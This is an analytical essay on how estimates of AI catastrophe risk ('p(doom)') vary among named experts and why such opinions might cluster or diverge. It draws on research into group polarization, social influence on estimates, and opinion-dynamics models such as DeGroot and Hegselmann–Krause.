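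So the same person could count as an optimist or as a typical member of a company's safety team, depending on how he combined his reasoning with his sense that its answer was too high. Both estimates are given to two decimal places, which is more precision than is justified.

Another blogger, who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, gives an estimate that depends heavily on which causes are counted. He puts the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone at 2.6%, but sees perhaps an 8% chance that AI will lead to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, for a total of around 10%. He gave these figures in a review that disputed Soares and Yudkowsky's near certainty. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, replied that the review nevertheless "gets the most important part right".

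In log-odds, Robins's June 2025 estimate of 2.76% is closer to the 95% given by Soares, the president of MIRI, than to the firmest sceptics' one in a million (6.5 away compared with 10.3). In percentage points it is much closer to the sceptics' figure, but the gap between those two could still matter for policy. A government that believed 2.76% would have good reason to spend heavily on prevention, whereas one that believed one in a million might reasonably give priority to other problems.

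Other sceptics cannot be placed on either scale. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, reject all such forecasts. They argue that the numbers are too unreliable to guide policy because forecasters have neither a record of similar events nor an established theory from which to calculate the risk. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, criticises the arguments behind high estimates in a series of posts called *Exaggerating the Risks*, but rejecting those arguments does not establish what the right number is.

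### People between the camps

Four well-known estimates fall between the company camp's usual range and MIRI's. Only one of them is recent.

| Person | Reported figure | What the person said |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Christiano | 46% | April 2023: humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI |
| Holden Karnofsky | 50% | August 2022: little sympathy for anyone below 10% or above 90% on AI takeover, if transformative AI came very soon |
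| Zvi Mowshowitz | 70% | September 2025: "doom", no time limit |
| Dan Hendrycks | above 80% | 2023: "doom", no time limit; about 20% two years earlier |

Christiano has not publicly updated his estimate. Axios reported that in his September 2026 statement on joining OpenAI's board, he said "most people could die" if humans lose control of superintelligence. The word "could" fits his 2023 view that AI might take over and leave much of humanity alive.

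Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, doesn't seem to have said 50% in the post usually cited for it. He was criticising people who were highly confident either way, and 50% is the midpoint of the range he thought reasonable. He joined Anthropic in 2025, so sorting by employer would now put him in the company camp.

Hendrycks's estimate rose by at least 2.8 in log-odds in two years. He crossed most of the distance between the company camp and MIRI without joining either. His figure is three years old and could change that much again in either direction, so old estimates on a chart may not reflect people's current views.

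Even without the outdated figures, there is no gap between the camps. Irving's 50% and Mowshowitz's 70% are recent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, said 70% to 80% in April 2025, the same month that Duvenaud said 85%. David Krueger, a machine learning professor who co-wrote work on gradual disempowerment with Duvenaud, has said 75%. Joep Meindertsma, the founder of PauseAI, gives 40%. According to PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, the remaining 60% "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his figure would presumably be much closer to MIRI's if he expected the campaign for a pause to fail.

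The widest gap between named people's estimates, from Amodei's 25% to Soares's 95%, is therefore between 50% and 70%. The lower boundary is just as unclear. The statistician Nate Silver gave 5% to 10% in January 2025, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave 12% that August. Robins and Bentham's Bulldog can each fall on either side of that boundary.

These people answered different questions, so the lack of a clear gap between their estimates might be due to wording. If everyone estimated the chance of extinction by 2100, Krueger's and Duvenaud's figures might drop towards those of the company camp, leaving a real gap below MIRI's. But wording might also explain the apparent camps, since Soares's 95% depends on its condition too. On current evidence, the named estimates look like one long, uneven spread, with MIRI's leaders at one end and a few near-zero answers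 at the other.

### How public lists distort the picture

Most people see these estimates in lists, which leave out anyone who gives no number. Nanda, Narayanan, Kapoor, Marks and Coxon have all published views on the risk, but none of those views can be plotted on a chart. People who decline to give a number may also differ from those who give one. If they are more uncertain than average, as Nanda's reason for declining suggests, leaving them out makes the field look more confident than it is.

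Fame and confidence skew the selection further. A journalist who needs two quotes to show how widely experts disagree will prefer estimates of 99.99% and 0% to 12% and 30%. Yampolskiy and Andreessen therefore appear repeatedly, though hardly anyone shares either view. People with moderate estimates usually get onto a list only if they are well known for something else.

How close the figures look also depends on the compiler's purpose. The experts quoted in If Anyone Builds It all signed a 2023 statement that called for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority, and none of them gives a single figure below 20%. PauseAI ranks its entries beside ten rounds of Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumps, but its list does include LeCun and a warning that definitions differ and time horizons are often missing. It also gives only the mean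 for Bensinger's 44 respondents, so answers that ranged from near zero to near certainty appear as one figure in the middle.

Podcasts have a similar bias. When an Effective Altruism Forum user searched 392 episodes of AI podcasts for p(doom) and described estimates ranging from 10% to 99%, readers objected that people who appear on such shows, or use the term, tend to have higher estimates. The user agreed and asked for episodes with guests below 5%. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King called the term a shibboleth of the subculture that worries about existential risk. If he is right, the people most willing to state a number disproportionately belong to that subculture. The host of the podcast Doom Debates reports that over a third of his guests either dispute the question or answer below 10% or above 90%, but he chooses guests to debate them.

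Copying then introduces errors. Legg's "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" is from 2011, before anybody had built a large language model, yet one list dates it to May 2025. Some lists give Yoshua Bengio 50%, but in the 2023 interview they cite, he said about 20%. The 50% in that interview was his probability that AI would reach human level within a decade, one of the inputs to his estimate. Grey and Segerie's paper, which is part of a textbook, reprints a dozen famous figures from earlier lists without dates, so students can't tell from the book that Karnofsky's was three years old when it came out.

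Compilers also have to choose which number to list when one person gives two. In June 2024 Hinton said that he personally thought the risk was more than 50%, but that 10% to 20% was plausible once he took other people's opinions into account. *If Anyone Builds It* quotes the first number and Axios the second. His personal figure falls between the camps, while his adjusted figure puts him among the company staff. One LessWrong critic of p(doom) wanted compilers to use only unadjusted figures. The critic had failed at every attempt to tell a concrete story in which superintelligence went well, so they asked to be counted as 100% when calculating an average.

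The usual lists of estimates leave out far more people than they include. They have figures for perhaps twenty people who have ever worked at the leading AI companies, several of them chief executives or founders. Nolan reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of those companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. We can't tell from the letter whether the estimates of the signatories who aren't on the lists cluster around 15% or range from 1% to 90%.

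## What happens to opinion inside like-minded groups?

Where people in a camp agree, talking to each other may be part of the reason. Psychologists have studied such conversations since the early 1960s. Their best-known finding is that when people who already lean the same way discuss a subject, their average opinion moves further in that direction. Psychologists call this group polarization. Unlike political polarization, in which two sides move apart, group polarization can happen within a single group.

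### From risky choices to extreme attitudes

In 1961 James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, gave management students stories about people choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more rewarding one. In one story, an engineer could keep a secure job or join a new company that might fail. Each student wrote down the lowest chance of success at which they would recommend the risk, then discussed the stories in a small group until everyone agreed. On average, the groups accepted worse odds than their members had alone, which surprised people who thought of committees as cautious.

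Psychologists named the effect the "risky shift", but groups became more cautious on some stories, such as one about a couple with serious disagreements deciding whether to marry. Discussion seemed to strengthen whichever tendency people already had.

Serge Moscovici and Marisa Zavalloni showed in 1969 that the effect extended beyond risk. They asked French secondary-school students what they thought of President de Gaulle and of Americans, first alone, then as a group that had to agree, then alone again. The students were mildly favourable to de Gaulle and mildly unfavourable to Americans at first. After the discussions they liked de Gaulle more and Americans less, even in their individual answers. Moscovici and Zavalloni thought that people had to care about the subject for this to happen, according to EBSCO's summary of the research. This might explain why earlier experiments, in which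 people judged the lengths of lines, had found only conformity.

In 1970 David Myers and George Bishop tested whether discussion could push groups' views further apart. They used a questionnaire to sort American high-school students into groups with high, medium or low racial prejudice, and had them discuss racial issues. Other groups discussed unrelated topics for comparison. The gap between the prejudiced and the tolerant groups widened after they talked about race.

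That result is more impressive than it looks, because regression to the mean should shrink the gap when people are sorted by their scores. Some of the students with the highest scores had probably answered unusually high that day and would have scored lower a second time without any discussion.

We can learn little from these experiments about the spread of opinion within groups. Stoner required unanimity, so his groups' final answers had no spread. An experiment by Muzafer Sherif, published in 1936, is more informative. He asked people in a dark room to say how far a point of light had moved, and their answers drifted towards the middle of the group's range. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Group Decision Making* points out that this looks like the opposite of group polarization, but Sherif's participants gave their judgements without discussing them. People can therefore converge without becoming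 more extreme.

### Why discussion moves the average

Eugene Burnstein and Amiram Vinokur attributed group polarization to the arguments people hear. Members of a like-minded group mostly know arguments for their own side, but each knows different ones. When they share these arguments in discussion, everyone ends up with more reasons for what they already believed.

Suppose three people start at even odds of an AI catastrophe. Each separate argument that it will happen multiplies their odds by 1.5, and each argument that it won't divides them by 1.5. The first person knows three arguments for, which puts her at 77%. The second knows two different arguments for and one against, which puts him at 60%. The third knows one further argument for and the same one against, which leaves her at 50%. Their average is 62%. After they share their arguments, all three know six for and one against, so they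 all arrive at 88%, higher than any of their estimates before sharing.

The problem is which arguments the three people heard, not how they reasoned. A fourth person who brought four new arguments against would have pulled all three down to 60%. The theory also implies that discussion should change opinions little when everyone has already read the same books and posts, because nobody has anything new to share. Long-standing colleagues at MIRI or Anthropic may already share the older arguments about AI risk, though not new evidence about AI systems.

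The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to see themselves as at least as perceptive, brave or principled as their peers. Someone who is proud of taking AI risk seriously may find that her new colleagues take it just as seriously, and then adopt a stronger position to stay ahead of the average. This can happen even if she knows only her colleagues' positions and hasn't heard their arguments.

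In *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, Burnstein and Vinokur maintained that arguments alone adequately explained the shift in people's opinions. They were replying to Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron, who held that social comparison motivates people to shift and that arguments make the shift easier. In some experiments, people shifted after learning only each other's positions. This doesn't rule out Burnstein and Vinokur's explanation, because a person who hears that a respected colleague says 90% will probably try to think of reasons for it.

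The two explanations make opposite predictions for a group split into two factions of similar size. If people compare themselves mainly with their own side, the factions should move apart, but if they respond to arguments, the factions should move closer because each hears new arguments from the other. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments of this kind with 455 undergraduates. The factions moved much closer together, and ordinary group polarization also appeared but was small by comparison. This favours the arguments explanation and suggests that the presence of opponents can matter more than group polarization.

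In a 1986 meta-analysis of experiments, Daniel Isenberg concluded that both mechanisms contribute to polarization and that persuasive arguments tend to have the larger effect. But the experiments mostly studied strangers in laboratories, who have little reason to care what the others think of them. Social comparison could easily matter more among colleagues who depend on each other for jobs, funding and friendship.

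A third account, from John Turner and his colleagues, is that people who see themselves as members of a group try to match its typical position, and judge what is typical partly by contrast with other groups. In 1990 Michael Hogg, Turner and Barbara Davidson tested this with groups that expected to confront a riskier group, a more cautious one, or both. They reported that groups facing a riskier opponent became more cautious, groups facing a more cautious opponent became riskier, and groups facing both converged on their original average.

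On this account, estimates of catastrophe should move differently in each of the three camps in the popular picture. They should rise in MIRI's circle, which mostly argues with people less worried than itself, and fall among optimists. Company safety staff have critics on both sides, so their estimates should converge without shifting much in either direction.

People may become more extreme just by repeating their own views. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members stated their own view and how often they heard the others'. Members who stated their view repeatedly became more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. Repetition may have a similar effect on a person who gives the same p(doom) on many podcasts.

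### Boulder and Colorado Springs

Most of these experiments focused more on a group's average opinion than on disagreement within the group. In 2005, David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie ran an experiment in Colorado that measured both (*What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, 2007). They recruited 63 people from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative, and screened them to check that they fitted their city's reputation.

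Ten groups, each from a single city and usually of six people, discussed whether the United States should sign a treaty on global warming, whether employers should practise affirmative action, and whether states should allow civil unions for same-sex couples. For each question, participants recorded their opinions privately on a ten-point scale, spent about fifteen minutes trying to reach a group decision, and then recorded their private opinions again.

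On all three issues, liberals became more liberal and conservatives more conservative. If each average had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all six (two cities, three issues) moving in these directions would be 1 in 64. The evidence is a bit weaker than that because the same people discussed all three issues, so their shifts were not independent.

The gap between the cities therefore widened. Members of each group also agreed more closely than before, even in their private answers, so they were not just going along with the group in public. Both changes increase the between-group share of variance. The popular picture of AI risk would require the same pattern, with camps becoming more united internally and moving further apart.

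The experiment was small, though, and every group was like-minded. There were no mixed groups, and nobody answered twice without any discussion, so we can't tell how much of the change came from talking to like-minded people in particular. The ten-point scale is also a problem, because a group that already leans strongly one way has little room left to move. If its average shifts towards the end of the scale, its members' answers have to bunch up there.

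It is also odd that fifteen minutes made any difference, since people in Boulder had presumably spent years among liberal neighbours and should already have heard most of the liberal arguments. Perhaps neighbours rarely discuss affirmative action in any depth, or perhaps the shift wears off within days. The researchers measured opinions only on the day, so we can't tell which explanation is right. Sunstein (2009) nevertheless thinks that group polarization affects much of ordinary life, from economic decisions to where people choose to live. He also warns that a group cut off from outsiders can discredit whatever those outsiders say, so that nothing interrupts the polarization.

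A much larger experiment supports part of the Colorado result. *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000) studied more than 500 mock juries with over 3,000 members. When the juries rated how severely a defendant should be punished, discussion raised high ratings and lowered low ones, as group polarization predicts. But when they set an amount of money, discussion systematically pushed the award above what the median juror had wanted beforehand. The researchers suggest that arguments for a higher award are more persuasive than arguments for a lower one.

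*Deliberating About Dollars* also found that discussion made the amounts vary more from jury to jury. After deliberating, two juries that heard the same case can reach very different amounts. Agreement inside a group is therefore poor evidence that another group with the same facts would have reached the same answer.

### When people see only each other's numbers

People often learn each other's P(doom) without hearing the reasons for it. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested what this does to factual estimates. In sessions of twelve, they seated 144 students alone at computers in Zurich and asked them six questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006 (198).

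Each student answered every question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's individual answers for another two, and nothing for the remaining two. They could not talk, and the researchers paid them for accuracy, not for agreeing.

Students' estimates drew together when they saw the others' answers, but the spread hardly changed when they saw none. The group as a whole did not become significantly more accurate. The researchers measured accuracy on a logarithmic scale because a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary average. For the question about murders, the ordinary average of the first guesses was 838, while the average on the logarithmic scale corresponded to 174.

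The relation between spread and accuracy follows from an identity:

average individual error = error of the group's average + spread

Here each error is a squared distance from the truth, and the spread is the average squared distance from the group's average. Suppose three people guess 10, 20 and 60 and the truth is 40. Their average is 30, so the group's error is 100, the spread is about 467 and the average individual error is about 567. If they see each other's answers and move to 25, 30 and 35, their average and the group's error stay the same, but the spread falls to about 17 and the average individual error to about 117.

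Each of the three people is now much closer to the truth, but an outsider who consults them is worse off in one respect, because their range of guesses no longer includes the right answer. It has narrowed from 10 to 60 down to 25 to 35. Similarly, in Zurich, under social influence, the range of estimates had to include about one more person on each side of the middle before it contained the truth. The students also became more confident, though their group was no more accurate.

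Even students' first estimates seemed less spread out when they were about to see each other's answers. Lorenz and colleagues suggest the students may have felt uneasy about publishing an outlying guess. If so, some agreement among public estimates of AI risk could arise before anyone has been persuaded.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola challenged the pessimistic reading of these results with a bigger experiment, described in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018). They recruited 1,360 people online to estimate quantities such as the number of candies in a jar. In one condition, 40 people formed a network in which everyone had the same number of contacts. They answered three times, and between rounds they saw the average answer of their contacts.

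The spread of their answers fell by 43%, but this time accuracy improved. The average individual error fell by 23%, the error of the group's median by 12% and that of its mean by 10%. People in a control condition, who revised their answers without seeing anyone else's, reduced their spread and individual error by only about 3% each. Accuracy in the networks improved partly because people with worse first guesses changed their answers more. Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect an improvement of this kind.

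When one randomly chosen person had far more contacts than the rest, the spread fell by almost as much, 42%, but the group followed that person. If the central person's first guess pulled the group towards the truth, the error of the group's mean fell by 43%, and if it pulled the group away, the error rose by 19%. Averaged over all the trials, accuracy did not reliably improve. A camp with one famous founder probably resembles this network more than the egalitarian one, so its accuracy may depend a lot on whether the founder is right.

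Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four such experiments with 2,885 participants in total. They found that the effect of a network's shape depends on how the first estimates are distributed, so the same network can help on one question and hurt on another.

Narrowing is the more robust result, while whether accuracy improves or worsens depends on the circumstances. Like Sherif's participants, people in most of these experiments moved towards the group's average and not beyond it. Seeing colleagues' numbers may therefore make a camp more united without making it more extreme.

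### Like-minded groups that moderate

In Finland, Kimmo Grönlund, Kaisa Herne and Maija Setälä tested whether rules for civil discussion can prevent group polarization. In *Does enclave deliberation polarize opinions?* (2015), they report that people opposed to immigration became more tolerant even after talking only to each other. An earlier version, *Deliberation within and across Enclaves* (2013), gives the detailed numbers.

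The researchers measured attitudes to immigration on a scale from 0 (against) to 14 (in favour), left out people near the middle, and assigned the rest at random to like-minded or mixed groups. The 207 participants first heard a briefing on basic facts, then talked for a little over three hours in groups of about eight. A moderator read out rules about respecting others and justifying opinions, and stepped in when somebody dominated the discussion. Another 369 people only filled in the surveys.

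| Participants | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against immigration, like-minded groups | 5.05 | 5.73 | +0.67 |
| Against immigration, mixed groups | 4.33 | 6.12 | +1.80 |
| Against immigration, surveys only | 4.21 | 4.70 | +0.50 |
| In favour, like-minded groups | 10.44 | 10.73 | +0.29 |
| In favour, mixed groups | 9.95 | 9.90 | −0.06 |
| In favour, surveys only | 10.06 | 9.55 | −0.51 |

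Opponents of immigration in like-minded groups moved towards the middle, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Three weeks later they had moved further, and 16 of the 42 had crossed the scale's midpoint. Supporters in like-minded groups moved slightly away from the middle, as the theory predicts.

This evidence is less clear because people on both sides who only filled in surveys drifted about half a point towards the middle. Grönlund and colleagues suggest that the surveys made them reflect on immigration, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern, since the researchers had selected people whose scores were far from the middle.

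Relative to that drift, opponents in like-minded groups moderated by only about 0.2 points, while supporters became about 0.8 points more extreme. The gap between the two sides shrank by about 0.4 points in the like-minded groups and by a full point among people who had no discussion, so talking to like-minded people may have kept the sides further apart. The comparison is rough because the opponents who failed to turn up were more hostile to immigration than those who came.

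The Finnish study is therefore good evidence against the idea that both sides always become more extreme, but weaker evidence that moderators and rules cancel group polarization. Discussion in mixed groups had a clearer effect, at least on opponents of immigration, who moved by 1.80 points. The study's tables give averages for the discussion groups but not the spread of opinion, so they don't show whether members came to agree more.

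It is also hard to predict who will become more extreme. In *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017) found no difference in social background, thinking or emotional profile between the Finnish participants who became more extreme and those who became more moderate.

Other experiments have also found moderation in like-minded groups. *Deliberation and Polarization* describes a preregistered experiment in which 216 people divided real money between themselves and a local refugee organisation. Discussion consistently moved their decisions towards standards of fairness, even among the like-minded. George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think* reports on a 2019 study by Becker and colleagues, in which members of one-party groups became more accurate and less polarized in their factual beliefs about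 politics after seeing each other's answers. Becker noted that these participants wanted to be accurate, and that people who want to stir up controversy might behave differently.

### How reliable is the classic effect?

Researchers have reproduced group polarization many times, on subjects from gambling to juries. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization* covers eleven experiments, most of them in West Germany and some on estimates of probability. But much of the classic work used small groups of students and predates preregistration, so published effects may be larger than the true ones. The mock juries are stronger evidence because there were so many of them.

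The later experiments limit this work more than they refute it. Group polarization seems most likely when everyone leans the same way, members have new arguments for their side, and nobody argues for the other. Identity and reputation probably strengthen it. Including opponents, providing balanced information and rewarding accuracy all seem to weaken it, though few studies vary only one of these at a time.

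AI safety organisations have some features from each list. Their staff care a great deal about the subject and know each other's views, but many also read their critics and pride themselves on changing their minds. Nobody can reward them for being right about extinction, which was also true of the forecasters in the 2022 tournament.

### What the theory predicts for a camp

Group polarization theory suggests that a camp's average estimate will become more extreme than the average of its members' estimates when they joined. Together with the studies of convergence, it also suggests that members' estimates will move closer together. Either change can happen without the other. For example, if three colleagues join with estimates of 60%, 75% and 90% and later give 74%, 75% and 76%, they have converged, but their average is still 75%.

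If new evidence instead doubles each person's odds, the three will say 75%, 86% and 95%. Their average has risen and their range has shrunk from 30 percentage points to about 20, but they are exactly as far apart in log-odds as before. A camp that moves towards 0% or 100% will appear to converge in percentage points even if the gaps between its members' log-odds stay the same. A real fall in disagreement should reduce the spread in log-odds too.

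A group's average can also become more extreme just because a dissenter adopts the majority's view. If four people say 80% and one says 20%, their mean is 68%. It rises to 80% when the fifth joins the majority, although nobody has gone beyond the majority's original view. The size and direction of a shift can also depend on whether it is measured by the mean or the median. The five MIRI employees in Bensinger's 2021 survey had a mean of 80% and a median of 70% on the misalignment question. If they had all settled on 80%, their median would have risen by ten points, and if they had all settled on 70%, their mean would have fallen by ten.

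For some camps, it isn't clear which direction counts as more extreme. Unlike an attitude scale, a probability scale has no neutral middle. Someone at 20% is less worried than someone at 50%, but far more worried than the typical AI researcher in the 2023 survey, who said 5%. The theory predicts that estimates will rise in MIRI's circle and fall among firm sceptics. For company safety staff, the persuasive-arguments account predicts that the direction will depend on which arguments they haven't yet heard, while the identity account predicts that they may not move at all.

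## Can groups agree internally and stay far apart?

In laboratory experiments, people who see each other's estimates usually move closer together. If that continued for years, everyone who argues about AI risk might end up with the same p(doom). Theorists study this possibility by applying a rule for how one person responds to others repeatedly to a whole group. Some rules lead to one shared opinion, while others lead to camps that agree internally but stay far apart.

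### Averaging with everybody

The simplest rule comes from the statistician Morris DeGroot. DeGroot (1974) described a group whose members repeatedly revise their opinions in the light of everyone else's. Each person's new estimate is a weighted average of the current ones:

new pᵢ = wᵢ₁p₁ + wᵢ₂p₂ + … + wᵢₙpₙ

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j. The weights are never negative, add up to 1 for each person, and stay the same from round to round.

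Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, explain when people who repeatedly average the opinions of those they listen to end up agreeing. Everyone must listen to everyone else, directly or through other people, and opinions must not cycle forever, as they would if two people swapped views each round. Then someone with the lowest estimate always listens to somebody higher, and someone with the highest listens to somebody lower, so the range shrinks until it vanishes. The final opinion is an average of the starting ones, weighted by each person's influence. If everyone listens only to a founder, they all end up with the founder's first estimate.

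Consensus can take a long time, though. Suppose three people start at 10%, 20% and 30%, and another three at 90%, 95% and 99%. In each round, everyone adopts a weighted average of all six estimates, with 99% of the weight split equally within their own trio and 1% given to the other. After one round, the members of each trio have identical estimates, but the gap between the trios has shrunk by only 2%, from 74.7 percentage points to 73.2. After 34 rounds, about half the original gap remains. A survey at that point would show two camps, each in full agreement, even though all six people are moving toward a consensus.

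Real people also change whom they listen to. Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, finds that random changes in connections can help sparse networks agree but can cause lasting disagreement in well-connected ones.

In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson noticed that many models of opinion change ended in universal agreement, while studies of real communities found two opposed sides. He wondered "what on earth one must assume" for a model to produce that split.

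Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen developed a version of the averaging model in which people never entirely let go of their first opinion. In one of their examples, four people start at 25, 25, 75 and 85 and end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The third person never moves and the others move only part of the way, so the members of each pair agree but the two pairs stay 15 apart.

### Ignoring people who are too far away

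Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, explored a different assumption, that people take no notice of opinions too far from their own. In each round, everyone moves to the plain average of all opinions within a fixed distance, including their own:

new pᵢ = average of every pⱼ for which |pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ tolerance

The rule is easy to work through by hand. The table starts with nine invented estimates and a tolerance of 15 percentage points.

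| Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5.7% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| 5% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| 10% | 9.3% | 10.1% | 12.8% |
| 20% | 16.3% | 13.1% | 12.8% |
| 30% | 25.0% | 20.6% | 12.8% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| 90% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |
| 95% | 88.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% |

In the first round, each person averages their own estimate with all others within 15 points of it. The person at 2% averages 2, 5 and 10, and moves to 5.7%. The person at 5% also includes the 20% estimate, which is exactly 15 points away. The person at 30% includes only the 20% estimate besides their own, and the person at 50% has nobody within range. The three highest estimates are all within 15 points of each other, so those three people agree after this round.

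In the second round, the person who began at 20% is close enough to hear all of the lowest five. By the third round those five are within 15 points of each other, so they compute the same average. After that nothing changes, because the people at 12.8%, 50% and 88.3% are too far apart to influence each other. The people who started at 2% and 30% now agree. They were too far apart to listen to each other until the third round, but the people between them had drawn their estimates closer together.

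This is convergence without group polarization. The top three average 88.3% at both the start and the end, and the person who started at 95% has become less extreme. The average of the lowest five falls from 13.4% to 12.8%, but only because the 5% and 10% estimates each counted in four people's first averages and the 30% estimate counted in only two. Averaging cannot move anyone outside the range of the original estimates.

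### How much the tolerance matters

The same nine people can form six groups or one, depending on how far they are willing to listen.

| Tolerance, in percentage points | Where the nine people end up |
|---|---|
| 5 | three at 5.6%, two at 92.5%, and one each at 20%, 30%, 50% and 80% |
| 10 | three at 6.9%, two at 22.5%, one at 50%, three at 88.6% |
| 15 | five at 12.8%, one at 50%, three at 88.3% |
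| 20 | six at 18.5%, three at 88.3% |
| 30 | six at 19.5%, three at 85.1% |
| 40 | all nine at 39.6% |

The person at 50% changes their estimate the most when everyone becomes slightly more open-minded. They stay at 50% with a tolerance of 15 points, but with a tolerance of 20 they take the person at 30% into account and end up at 18.5%.

Hegselmann and Krause simulated the rule with 625 random opinions between 0 and 1. In their example runs, a tolerance of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, 0.15 left two camps, and 0.25 led to consensus. People at the ends of the range have neighbours on only one side, so they move inwards and bunch up. People in the thinly populated areas nearby then move towards the bunches until a gap wider than the tolerance opens, and under this rule such a gap never closes. The nine people needed a wider tolerance for consensus because nobody started between 50% and 80%.

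More tolerance doesn't always mean fewer camps. *Equivalent bounded confidence processes* (2025) mentions an example, found by Hegselmann, in which a slight increase in tolerance turned a consensus into five clusters.

The result also depends on the scale used to measure the distance between estimates. Suppose people average log-odds instead of percentages, and listen to anyone within 1 unit of log-odds, meaning anyone whose odds are within a factor of about 2.7 of their own. The same nine people then settle into three groups of three, at about 6.5%, 25% and 90%. That looks a lot like the popular picture of three camps, and it came from changing the units. *A new degree of freedom for opinion dynamics models* (Carpentras, 2020) shows more generally that the choice of scale can strongly change how Hegselmann and Krause's models behave. Nobody has measured whether people who discuss AI risk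 judge distance in percentage points, in log-odds or in some other way, which may not involve the number at all.

### When averaging does push people outwards

Hegselmann and Krause also tried a lopsided tolerance, in which people with high opinions listen further upwards than downwards, and people with low opinions do the reverse. In the strongest version, someone at 80% whose tolerance covers 30 points in total would listen to people up to 24 points higher but only 6 points lower. The three people at 80%, 90% and 95% would then settle at about 93.8% instead of 88.3%. This is group polarization, though their average still can't pass 95%, the highest starting estimate.

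A worse problem for the theory is that its camps survive only if people ignore outsiders completely. In *Differentiation without Distancing*, Mäs and Flache (2013) gave simulated people a 1% chance of being influenced by someone whose opinion was outside their tolerance. The clusters formed as before, then slowly merged. People who disagree about AI risk read and answer each other, as Max Harms of MIRI did when he replied to the blogger Bentham's Bulldog. If such exchanges moved people even slightly toward each other, and nothing pushed them apart, the camps should be drifting together.

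### Exchanging arguments instead of numbers

Mäs and Flache therefore replaced averaging with an exchange of arguments. In their model, a person's opinion is the average of the arguments they currently have in mind, each worth +1 if it is for a claim and −1 if it is against. Someone with three arguments on each side has an opinion of 0. If they hear a new argument in favour and forget an old one against, they have four against two, and their opinion rises to 0.33. People are more likely to talk to those with similar opinions, and someone at 0.33 will pass on a favourable argument two times out of three, so small leanings can reinforce themselves.

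In one simulation, 100 people all started with an opinion of exactly 0, each holding five random arguments for and five against. If they had averaged their opinions, everyone would have stayed at 0. The model gave nobody a desire to differ from others, yet opinions had formed two peaks after about 15,000 conversations, and after about 30,000 almost everyone was at one end of the scale or the other.

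The result depends on a very strong preference for similar partners. With a weak preference, every run ended in consensus, because people kept hearing arguments from the other side and passing them on to their friends. The weakest preference that produced any permanent split did so in only one run in 500.

Mäs and Flache also tested the idea on 96 people, in groups of eight. Participants had to say where a leisure centre should go between two imaginary towns. Half began with two arguments for town A and one for town B, and the other half with the reverse. They exchanged messages first with the three people whose arguments leaned the same way, then with the four whose arguments leaned the other way.

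When participants exchanged arguments, the two sides moved apart during the first phase and back together during the second. When they saw only each other's opinions, the first phase made no significant difference. This fits the theory well, but the researchers had arranged the arguments so that like-minded partners could never give each other a new one for the opposing side. They also excluded six of 18 sessions because too many people had started out favouring the "wrong" town. The experiment shows that one-sided arguments can drive groups apart, but it gives less evidence about how one-sided real conversations are.

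Exchanging arguments doesn't necessarily create two camps either. *Validating argument-based opinion dynamics with survey experiments* (2022) compares a related model with 1,078 people's opinions on six ways of generating electricity. On five of the six, opinion leaned clearly to one side, which the model can produce when everyone's opinion moves in the same direction.

### Scientists who distrust the other side's evidence

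All these models leave out the possibility that evidence might show who is right. *Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) adds it. The paper's motivating case was the dispute over whether Lyme disease can persist after a short course of antibiotics, in which doctors on both sides want to help the same patients but dismiss each other's findings.

Their imaginary scientists choose between two treatments. Everyone knows that A works half the time. B works more often, but the scientists know only that it is either somewhat better or somewhat worse than A. Anyone who thinks B is probably better tries it several times and shares the results with everybody. The others keep using A, which teaches them nothing new.

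If the scientists all trusted each other's results, they would always reach a consensus, usually the right one. But here they trust a colleague less the more they disagree:

belief in the reported result = 1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − prior)

The prior is how likely the listener thought that result was before hearing the report, d is the difference between the two people's probabilities that B is better, and m controls how fast trust falls as d grows. With m = 2 and a prior of 75%, the listener fully believes a colleague who shares their view and is 85% sure of a report from someone 30 points away. If the colleague is 50 or more points away, the listener stays at 75% and the report has no effect.

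In O'Connor and Weatherall's example, one scientist is 60% confident in a true claim and another is 30% confident. The first gets seven successes in ten trials and rises to 88%. The second, who only partly trusts that result, rises to 45%. Both have moved towards the truth, but the gap between them has grown from 30 points to 43. It has also grown in log-odds, from about 1.3 to 2.2, whereas it would have stayed the same on that scale if both had fully trusted the result. Because the gap is wider, the second scientist will trust the first even less next time.

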